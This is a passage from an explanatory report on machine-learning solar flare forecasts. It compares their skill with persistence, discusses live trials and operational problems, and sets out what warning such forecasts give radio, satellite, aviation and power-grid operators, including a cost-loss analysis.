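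The table covers flares of M class or stronger within 24 hours. Its last column gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, for windows whose outcome differed from the previous window's. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for random guessing and −1 for a forecast that is always wrong.

| Forecast | TSS | HSS | Flare windows caught | Alarms that were false | Correlation when activity changed |
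|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.45 | 0.45 | 53% | 47% | −1 |
| Coronal images | 0.61 | 0.42 | 82% | 61% | 0.08 |
| Magnetograms | 0.58 | 0.37 | 84% | 65% | 0.06 |

Both networks easily beat persistence on the TSS but lose to it on the HSS. Francisco and colleagues gave flares extra weight in training, which produced more hits but also more false alarms, partly to show how this trade-off raises the TSS. For flares of at least C class, where they weighted both outcomes equally, the coronal network had a TSS of 0.74, compared with 0.73 for persistence.

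They conclude that the networks mainly detect whether the Sun is currently active or quiet, and do little better than guessing when its activity changes. The multimodal networks that Francisco and colleagues later tested had the same weakness.

The networks did better than "guessing" suggests. In the group of changed windows, every flare came after a quiet window and every quiet window came after a flare, so any forecast that takes current activity into account, as it should, will tend to get this group backwards. To score 0 instead of −1, a network needs information that persistence lacks.

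In the published figures, about 140 out of 1,000 windows had a flare, and about 65 of those followed a quiet window. The coronal network predicted about 115 of the 140 flares. Even if those included all 75 that followed an active window, it must also have predicted about 40 of the 65 that followed a quiet one. It gave about 180 false alarms in all. Even if they all came after quiet windows, they would make up less than a quarter of the roughly 795 windows that followed a quiet one and had no flare. So after a quiet window, the network predicted at least 60 per cent of the flares and gave a false alarm in less than a quarter of the windows without one.

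This is real skill, but it may come from recognising active months, when large regions and first flares are both common, rather than from any sign of the coming flare. Researchers could test this by comparing first flares only with quiet days from the same few weeks.

*A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods. IV. Evaluating Consecutive-Day Forecasting Patterns* found that every operational method it examined also failed to respond adequately to changes in activity. By contrast, a model built from decision trees in *Investigating the Efficacy of Topologically Derived Time Series for Flare Forecasting. II* (2025) correctly forecast when three regions would start to flare and when one of them would stop. But these cases don't show how often the model succeeds, and its TSS fell from 0.804 in validation to 0.524 on completely unseen data.

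Some first flares come from regions that were not visible the day before. NASA (2026) describes a model that predicts new active regions up to 12 hours before they appear. NJIT News' *New AI Model Detects Hidden Signs of Solar Eruptions* reports an average lead time of nearly nine hours for what may be the same model. The model predicts active regions rather than flares, but a flare model could use its predictions as an input.

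### What daily use adds to a test on stored data

Before a test on stored images, researchers find the active regions, cut them out and remove the bad images. *Machine learning applications in the heliosphere* (2026) notes that a working service must also handle new regions, several regions at once, regions that developed on the far side of the Sun, and flares outside the selected images.

The chance of a false alarm rises with the number of active regions on the Sun, which is often about seven. If a model raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of quiet regions, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one on 52 per cent of days with seven quiet regions. A false alarm rate that looks low for one region can therefore be too high for the whole disk, to which Alatum and Nikolau want to extend their model.

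The decision-tree model raised false alarms when a region was near the edge of the Sun. Leaving out those periods increased its accuracy from 72.6 to 76.9 per cent but barely changed its TSS, which went from 0.524 to 0.521. A region that rotates into view may also have been flaring for days on the far side, so a forecast can miss its first visible flare because the earlier ones were hidden.

Images can arrive late, damaged or not at all. Francisco and colleagues searched their archive for images whose average brightness was far from the 48-hour average, and flagged 20 to 65 images per channel out of 56,664. Most were partial views of the Sun during eclipses or satellite manoeuvres, but a few, especially at 94 Å, were good images of very bright flares. A live service with a similar filter could discard good data when the Sun is most active. The service also needs a rule for what to publish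 when an image is missing. Leka's comparison counted missing forecasts against the service.

SDO's instruments will also keep ageing after training ends. Researchers working with archived images can use corrections that took years to establish, but a live service must use the latest estimate. If that estimate is slightly wrong, the network's probabilities drift, and an alarm threshold chosen on older images no longer gives the same balance of hits and false alarms.

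Fixed thresholds can produce inconsistent warnings even without drift. The official forecast of 11 February 2026 put the chance of an M-class flare at 10 per cent and of an X-class flare at 5 per cent for each of the next three days (copy at DIAS, 2026). The thresholds that gave the best TSS in Camporeale and Berger's study were 20 per cent for M-class and 5 per cent for X-class. Applied to this forecast, they turn reasonable probabilities into an alarm for an X-class flare and an all-clear for the weaker M-class flare.

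Mistakes in the flare record also affect the verification. Francisco and colleagues cite an estimate that standard catalogues assign up to 8 per cent of flares to the wrong region and miss about 20 per cent of flares of M class or above. Some correct alarms would therefore be counted as false.

### Live tests and operating services

A student project at Texas Christian University shows what a small live test looks like. Hoang, Chataut and Pandey, in *Operational Verification of Deep Learning-Based Solar Flare Forecasts*, built a system that downloads the latest magnetogram of the whole Sun, forecasts whether a strong flare will follow within 12 hours, and later checks the answer. These are its results since 1 February 2026:

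| | Flare | No flare |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 189 | 336 |
| No alarm | 30 | 291 |

The network correctly forecast 86 per cent of the flare cases but also raised an alarm in 54 per cent of the quiet ones, giving a true skill statistic (TSS) of 0.33. It issued alarms in 62 per cent of all cases, and about 64 per cent of those alarms were false. If it had issued an alarm every time, 74 per cent would have been false.

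Hoang and colleagues write that performance improves over longer evaluation periods, citing a TSS of 0.17 for one month and 0.33 since February. If that month was the most recent one, the model had been doing worse lately. The 846 twelve-hour windows must also overlap heavily, so one flare can determine whether many forecasts count as correct. The project lost a week of evaluation to maintenance of the image service. It also did not compare the model with persistence, which would have been easy to do. Still, it published all four counts, which many professional studies do not.

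Shao and colleagues review the larger services and find only one neural network, Deep Flare Net, with its own long real-time test. It issued forecasts every six hours from January 2019 to June 2020. Only four M-class flares occurred in that period, and the network predicted one of them and raised 28 false alarms. One hit out of four is compatible with a true hit rate of anywhere from about 1 to 80 per cent, so the test is weak evidence of how well the network predicts M-class flares. The false alarms are more informative, because 28 for one correct warning would be a poor record in any period. For flares of at least C class, the network predicted 27 of 38 and had a TSS of 0.70.

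Two other services, SolarFlareNet and DeepSun, offer forecasts online, with SolarFlareNet updating daily, but neither has a published score for its live forecasts. Their published results come from cross-validation on old data, which a reader could easily mistake for the accuracy of the forecasts on the website. *Toward Operational Solar Flare Peak Flux Nowcasting* (2026) describes a service that estimates how strong a flare will become once it has started. Its public list avoids this confusion by marking whether each estimate was made in real time or afterwards.

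The best comparison between a new transformer and working services comes from X. Li and colleagues. They trained a video transformer on data up to 2022 and tested it on data from April 2023 to July 2024, against the combined forecasts of six models that submit to a NASA scoreboard. According to Shao and colleagues, the transformer had a TSS of 0.74, while the combined forecasts scored 0.77. The transformer caught 83 per cent of the flares and the combined forecasts 80 per cent, but 38 per cent of the transformer's alarms were false, compared with 20 per cent for the combined forecasts. The transformer performed about as well as existing services but no better, and it was not tested on live data.

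Developers can submit forecasts to the scoreboard automatically, and anyone can download them (COSPAR ISWAT). Shao and colleagues say the scoreboard also supplies skill scores, but Leka told the October 2025 panel that it had no verification system. Leka is probably right, because X. Li and colleagues had to calculate the six models' scores themselves.

### What the July 2026 model would need to show

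24 Канал does not mention a comparison with persistence, the rule that a region that flared in the past 24 hours will flare again in the next 24. The fixed baseline on the SDOBenchmark page is much weaker than this rule. Alatum and Nikolau could add the comparison without retraining their network. SDOBenchmark does not supply each region's flare history, but the GOES record does. If the network cannot beat persistence on the same samples, its score mostly reflects regions that were already active.

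The most informative test would cover regions that had produced no strong flare in the previous day. Alatum and Nikolau report that changes in the magnetic field over the last few hours are critical to the forecast. If so, their network should be better at identifying which of these regions are about to flare than a network given only one image or a rule based on region size.

The next step is a live trial. The researchers would have to fix the network and its threshold in advance, publish a daily forecast for every region, including those near the edge, and count a missing forecast as a failure. The scoreboard would provide a public, dated record of the forecasts. NOAA SWPC also has a testbed where researchers and forecasters test new tools in real working conditions.

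Measuring a hit rate of about 80 per cent with a standard error of 5 points takes 64 independent flare days. At the average frequency from 1998 to 2024, the trial would need about ten months to collect that many days for M-class flares and nearly seven years for X-class flares. Testing forecasts of first flares after a quiet day would take even longer, because these are rarer than flare days in general.

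## What warning a flare forecast can give to satellites, radio and power grids

Even a flare forecast that had passed a live trial would help only people who could take a precaution and who would have too little time to do so if they waited for a more reliable warning. An eruption can affect Earth through radiation, energetic particles and a coronal mass ejection. These arrive at different times, so the benefit of a 24-hour forecast differs for each.

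| What reaches Earth | Time after the eruption | Main effects | What a 24-hour flare forecast adds to watching the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays and ultraviolet light | About 8 minutes | Short-wave radio blackouts | The only warning before the effect begins |
| Energetic particles | About 10 minutes to many hours | Radiation exposure, satellite faults, polar radio blackouts | Up to a day, but few flares lead to a particle storm |
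| Coronal mass ejection | About 15 hours to several days | Geomagnetic storms, the main threat to power grids | Up to a day on top of the travel time, but most M-class flares eject nothing |

### Radio blackouts

Long-distance short-wave radio works because the upper layers of the ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the atmosphere, bend signals back towards the ground. A flare's X-rays and extreme ultraviolet light ionise a lower, denser layer on the sunlit side of Earth, according to the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center. Electrons collide more often in that layer, so signals passing through it lose energy and may disappear. This mainly affects frequencies from 3 to 30 megahertz, which ships and long-distance flights use.

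The official scale for radio blackouts follows the flare classes. NOAA (2023) lists these effects and average frequencies:

| Level | Weakest flare | Effect on short-wave radio on the sunlit side | Events per 11-year cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | M1 | Minor degradation, occasional loss of contact | 2,000 |
| R2 | M5 | Limited blackout, contact lost for tens of minutes | 350 |
| R3 | X1 | Wide-area blackout, contact lost for about an hour | 175 |
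| R4 | X10 | Blackout across most of the sunlit side for one to two hours | 8 |
| R5 | X20 | Complete blackout for several hours | Fewer than 1 |

A radio blackout begins as soon as the flare becomes visible from Earth. NOAA's forecasters issue an alert when a flare reaches M5, but by then the signal is already fading. Only a forecast can give radio users time to prepare, so radio blackouts are the strongest case for models like Alatum and Nikolau's.

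The benefit is modest, though. About four in five flares of at least M1.0 reach only level R1, which many users would barely notice. If an alarm for such flares is right one time in five, the chance of a blackout at R2 or above is only about 4 per cent. The alarm also covers a whole day, while the blackout typically lasts an hour or less and affects only the half of Earth in daylight. The NOAA center already publishes blackout probabilities for the next three days, so a new model would have to improve on those.

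### Particle storms

Particles allow a little more warning, though only about ten minutes for the fastest. They disrupt spacecraft electronics when they hit a sensitive part, according to NOAA. Earth's magnetic field guides them towards the poles, where they block short-wave radio and expose people on high-flying aircraft to extra radiation.

Astronauts outside their spacecraft are at greatest risk. NOAA recommends that they avoid the radiation hazard at level S3 of the five-level particle storm scale, and it calls the hazard unavoidable at S4 and S5. Ten minutes' warning may not be enough to end a spacewalk, so a warning the day before would be valuable.

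A flare forecast is a poor guide to particle storms. NOAA's averages imply only about one particle storm for every 30 to 40 flares of at least M1.0. Even if every storm came with such a flare, an alarm that is right one time in five would mean a less than 1 per cent chance of a storm. NOAA's direct forecasts of particle storms are more useful to mission planners. For several days in February 2026, for example, NOAA put the chance at 30 per cent.

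### Geomagnetic storms

A geomagnetic storm drives currents through long conductors such as power lines and pipelines. At level G3, grid operators may have to correct voltages. At G4, which occurs on about 60 days per solar cycle, protective devices may disconnect important equipment unnecessarily. At G5, which occurs on about four days per cycle, some grids may collapse and transformers may be damaged. In a briefing for a US emergency exercise, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) warned that outages could last weeks or months, depending on the storm's severity and the precautions taken.

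More is at stake for power grids than in a radio blackout, but a flare forecast is less necessary because forecasters can watch the coronal mass ejection leave the Sun. They estimate its size, speed and direction from coronagraph images, which block out the bright disk to show the faint gas around it. NOAA's *CME Arrival as Expected on 31 December, 2024* (2025) describes an ejection that left the Sun on 29 December and reached Earth on 31 December, close to the forecast time. Grid operators had about two days to prepare without a flare forecast.

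The strength of the storm was harder to predict. When the front of the cloud arrived, forecasters still thought anything from G1 to G3 was possible. A cloud disturbs Earth's field most when its own magnetic field points south for a long time. The coronagraph images do not show that direction, and a flare forecast doesn't help predict it either.

The forecast could still add up to 24 hours of warning to the time an ejection takes to reach Earth. The fastest ejections arrive in about 15 hours, so the extra time would matter for precautions that take longer than that, such as finishing repairs on an important power line. For quicker precautions, a grid operator can wait until an ejection is observed.

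### Flares with and without ejections

Most flares of at least M class occur without a coronal mass ejection. Li and colleagues collected 619 of these flares from May 2010 to December 2022, all from regions within 45 degrees of the central meridian, and found that 184, or 30 per cent, came with an ejection. The share was 58 per cent among the 120 flares of M5.0 or stronger and 23 per cent among those from M1.0 to M4.9, which make up most of what an M-class forecast predicts.

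A neural network published in February 2026 is designed to tell the two kinds of flare apart in advance from ten hourly magnetograms. It was compared with a Vision Transformer that received only the latest magnetogram.

| Flares | TSS with ten magnetograms | TSS with one magnetogram |
|---|---|---|
| M5.0 or stronger | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| M1.0 or stronger | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| C1.0 or stronger | 0.59 | 0.19 |

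The large gap suggests that how a region changes over several hours helps to show whether it will eject material. Li and colleagues looked for the physical reason in six regions. In the three that later produced an ejection, the magnetic flux along the boundary between the polarities decreased over the ten hours, while the other three showed no clear trend. Opposite fields may have been cancelling each other out. Li and colleagues caution that the field could instead have been tilting towards the horizontal, which looks similar in an ordinary magnetogram, and six regions are too few to show which explanation is right.

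The score for C-class flares is the least reliable. Subtracting the stronger flares leaves 154 C-class flares, and 117 of them (76 per cent) had an ejection, although weak flares should have ejections less often than strong ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the catalogue they used records only a fraction of the C-class flares without ejections, so ejections accompany C-class flares more often in the test than on the Sun.

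A bigger limitation for forecasting is that the network's predictions apply only if a flare occurs. Another model has to predict the flare first, and its errors carry over. Suppose that model's alarms are right one time in five, like those of the invented forecast used earlier. With ejections in 30 per cent of flares, the chance of an ejection after an alarm is 6 per cent. If half of those ejections hit Earth, the chance of a hit is 3 per cent.

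The second network can raise these odds. Suppose it correctly flags 80 per cent of the flares with an ejection and wrongly flags 19 per cent of those without, which gives a TSS of 0.61. If a flare were certain, a flag would raise the chance of an ejection from 30 to 64 per cent. If the flare alarm were right only one time in five, a flag would raise the chance from 6 to 13 per cent. The 13 per cent assumes that the network flags regions that do not flare as often as those that do, which is untested because Li and colleagues tried the network only on regions that flared.

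The direction of the cloud matters too. The Watchers reported that forecasters correctly expected the ejection from the X8.1 flare of 1 February 2026 to strike Earth only a glancing blow. They could not have predicted this from a flare forecast alone.

Storms can also occur without a strong flare, as when a filament outside an active region erupts and throws off a cloud. Fast streams of solar wind, the charged particles that constantly flow from the Sun, can cause storms too. These streams come from coronal holes, which look dark in ultraviolet images, and can reach 800 kilometres per second, about twice the wind's usual speed. *Improving Alerts of Hazardous Solar Gusts* (Stanley, 2026) describes a machine-learning model that forecasts the wind's speed at Earth four days ahead and estimates how likely a range of speeds are. This can warn grid operators of a hazard that even a perfect flare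 forecast would miss.

### Earlier and later warnings

EarlyDetect, a transformer announced in August 2026, is designed to warn of an active region before it appears. It uses the slight changes that a rising magnetic field causes in sound waves travelling through the Sun. According to the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT), the best version detected new regions an average of 9.24 hours before they became visible. The model is not operational, and it still produces some false alarms and late predictions. Many active regions never produce a major eruption, so detecting a new region is only weak evidence that a flare will follow.

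An earlier paper on the model, *Forecasting Continuum Intensity for Solar Active Region Emergence Prediction using Transformers* (Tirona, Patil and colleagues, 2026), reports a shorter average lead time of 4.73 hours. The model was trained and validated on 41 regions and tested on five. It was early for three of them and late for two. The standard deviation was 14.64 hours, which gives the average a standard error of about 6.5 hours, so the test can't show that the model is early on average.

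Tirona and colleagues divided the area around each region into tiles, and the model forecast the brightness of each tile up to 12 hours ahead. Of the 20 alarms they could time, six came between 27 and 70 hours before the tile actually darkened. An alarm that comes 70 hours early from a 12-hour forecast looks more like a false alarm than a success. Without those six, the alarms came about 13 hours late on average, or 8 hours late if one alarm that came 61 hours late is also left out. The published average of 9.24 hours may rest on stronger evidence, but it needs the same check.

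Satellites orbiting L1, a point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth in the direction of the Sun, measure the cloud shortly before it reaches Earth. The newest, SOLAR-1, began routine operations there on 10 June 2026 (NOAA, *SOLAR-1 Transition to Operations on June 10, 2026*, 2026). It measures the solar wind and monitors the Sun for ejections.

The warning time from L1 is simply the distance divided by the speed of the cloud:

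$$t = \frac{d}{v}$$

A cloud travelling at 800 kilometres per second covers the last 1.5 million kilometres to Earth in 31 minutes. At 1,500 kilometres per second it takes 17 minutes, and at 3,000 it takes 8. The fastest clouds, which are often the most dangerous, therefore give the least warning. But the satellite measures the direction of the cloud's magnetic field, which is the main thing forecasters could not tell from the images.

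A satellite farther from Earth would give more warning. *CubeSat Instrument Extends Solar Storm Warnings 10x* (Tognetti, 2026) describes HENON, a small spacecraft planned for an orbit 15 million kilometres from Earth. HENON's developers expect up to three hours of warning, which is the time a cloud moving at about 1,400 kilometres per second would take to cover that distance.

| Source of the warning | Typical time it gives | What remains uncertain |
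|---|---|---|
| EarlyDetect | 9.24 hours before a region appears, on average | Whether the region will ever flare |
| 24-hour flare forecast | Up to 24 hours before a flare | Whether the flare will occur, and whether a cloud will hit Earth |
| Images of an ejection | About 15 hours to several days before a storm | The direction of the cloud's magnetic field |
| Measurements at L1 | 15 to 60 minutes before a storm | How the field will change as the rest of the cloud passes |

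### What operators can do

Airlines have the clearest options. IATA, the airlines' trade association, lists rerouting flights, delaying those on polar routes and descending to a lower altitude. In October and November 2003, airlines flew lower between the United States and Europe on several days and changed their high-latitude routes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

Rerouting polar flights is expensive because the pole is a short cut between North America and Asia, and the longer routes may need refuelling stops. Almost 11,000 flights took polar routes in 2011, according to UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research. The American Meteorological Society's *Space Weather and Aviation*, written before the 2008 Olympics, quotes a United Airlines manager who put the cost of losing a polar route at hundreds of thousands of dollars per flight.

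Airlines therefore wait for strong evidence before changing polar flights. Wings Magazine, a trade publication, describes a policy of not flying polar routes when any of NOAA's three storm scales is at level 4 or 5, and of staying at or below about 31,000 feet when the particle storm scale is at level 3. NOAA's averages suggest that levels 4 and 5 occur on roughly 75 days per solar cycle, or about seven days a year. With seven independent regions on the Sun, the hypothetical flare forecast would raise at least one alarm on 59 per cent of days, which is too often for an airline to give up its polar routes each time.

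Satellite operators can correct a spacecraft's orientation when a geomagnetic storm disturbs it, which NOAA expects may be necessary from level G2 upwards. They also have to update their orbit predictions, because storms can increase the drag on satellites in low orbits. Grid operators can correct voltages as a storm develops. Crewed missions can keep astronauts inside during a particle storm.

Most of these responses follow a storm that has begun or is on its way. According to EARTH Magazine's *Who should be worried about space weather*, NOAA's forecasters phone airlines and power companies about approaching storms, while satellite operators can subscribe to alerts.

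### When a precaution is worth its cost

The cost-loss rule shows when an uncertain warning is worth acting on. Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L, and the chance of the harmful event is p. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. Taking it costs C whether or not the event occurs. The precaution therefore pays off on average if

$$pL > C, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

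If an alarm is right one time in five, p is 0.2, and acting on it makes sense only if the precaution would prevent a loss of more than five times its cost. A $10,000 precaution has to prevent a loss of more than $50,000. If it prevents only half the loss, the full loss has to be more than $100,000.

Missed flares also cause losses. In 1,000 cases, the invented forecast raises 121 alarms, of which 24 are hits, and misses 6 flares. A user who follows it takes 121 precautions and suffers 6 losses. Never acting would lead to 30 losses, and always acting would require 1,000 precautions. The table gives the total cost of each policy in units of the cost of one precaution.

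| Loss relative to the precaution | Never act | Follow the alarms | Always act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 90 | 139 | 1,000 |
| 20 times | 600 | 241 | 1,000 |
| 100 times | 3,000 | 721 | 1,000 |
| 200 times | 6,000 | 1,321 | 1,000 |

Following the alarms is the cheapest policy when the loss is between about 5 and 147 times the cost of the precaution. Below that range, false alarms cost more than the losses prevented. Above it, even six misses cost too much, and the user would do better to take the precaution every day or ask for a lower alarm threshold.

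In this rule, p is the chance of the harm, which is often much lower than the chance of a flare. An airline might pay $300,000 to move one flight off a polar route. Only about one in 13 flares of at least M1.0 reaches X1.0, the level at which aircraft lose short-wave contact for about an hour. If alarms for flares of at least M1.0 are right one time in five, the chance of such a blackout after an alarm is about 1.5 per cent. Rerouting would then pay off only if the blackout cost the flight more than about $20 million, which is very unlikely.

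A power company has even less reason to act on the alarm alone. The chance that a cloud will hit Earth is about 3 per cent in the example above, so an expensive precaution is worthwhile only if it would prevent a loss more than 33 times its cost. The company can wait for images of an ejection and usually still have most of a day to prepare. It could reasonably use the alarm for something that takes little effort, such as checking that enough staff are on call.

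A one-in-five alarm is worth acting on for people who have an easy precaution available and would suffer from the flare itself. A ship's crew that depends on short-wave radio could test a backup channel or send an important message early. A satellite operator could postpone a delicate manoeuvre by a day if the delay would cause almost no disruption.

For a spacewalk, the absence of an alarm may be more useful than an alarm. In the invented forecast, a region without an alarm has only a 0.7 per cent chance of producing a flare of M1.0 or stronger. If none of seven independent regions has an alarm, the chance of at least one such flare is about 5 per cent. If there is one particle storm for every 30 to 40 flares, the chance of a particle storm that day would be between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent. Eruptions on the far side of the Sun, which the forecast doesn't cover, could add to that risk.
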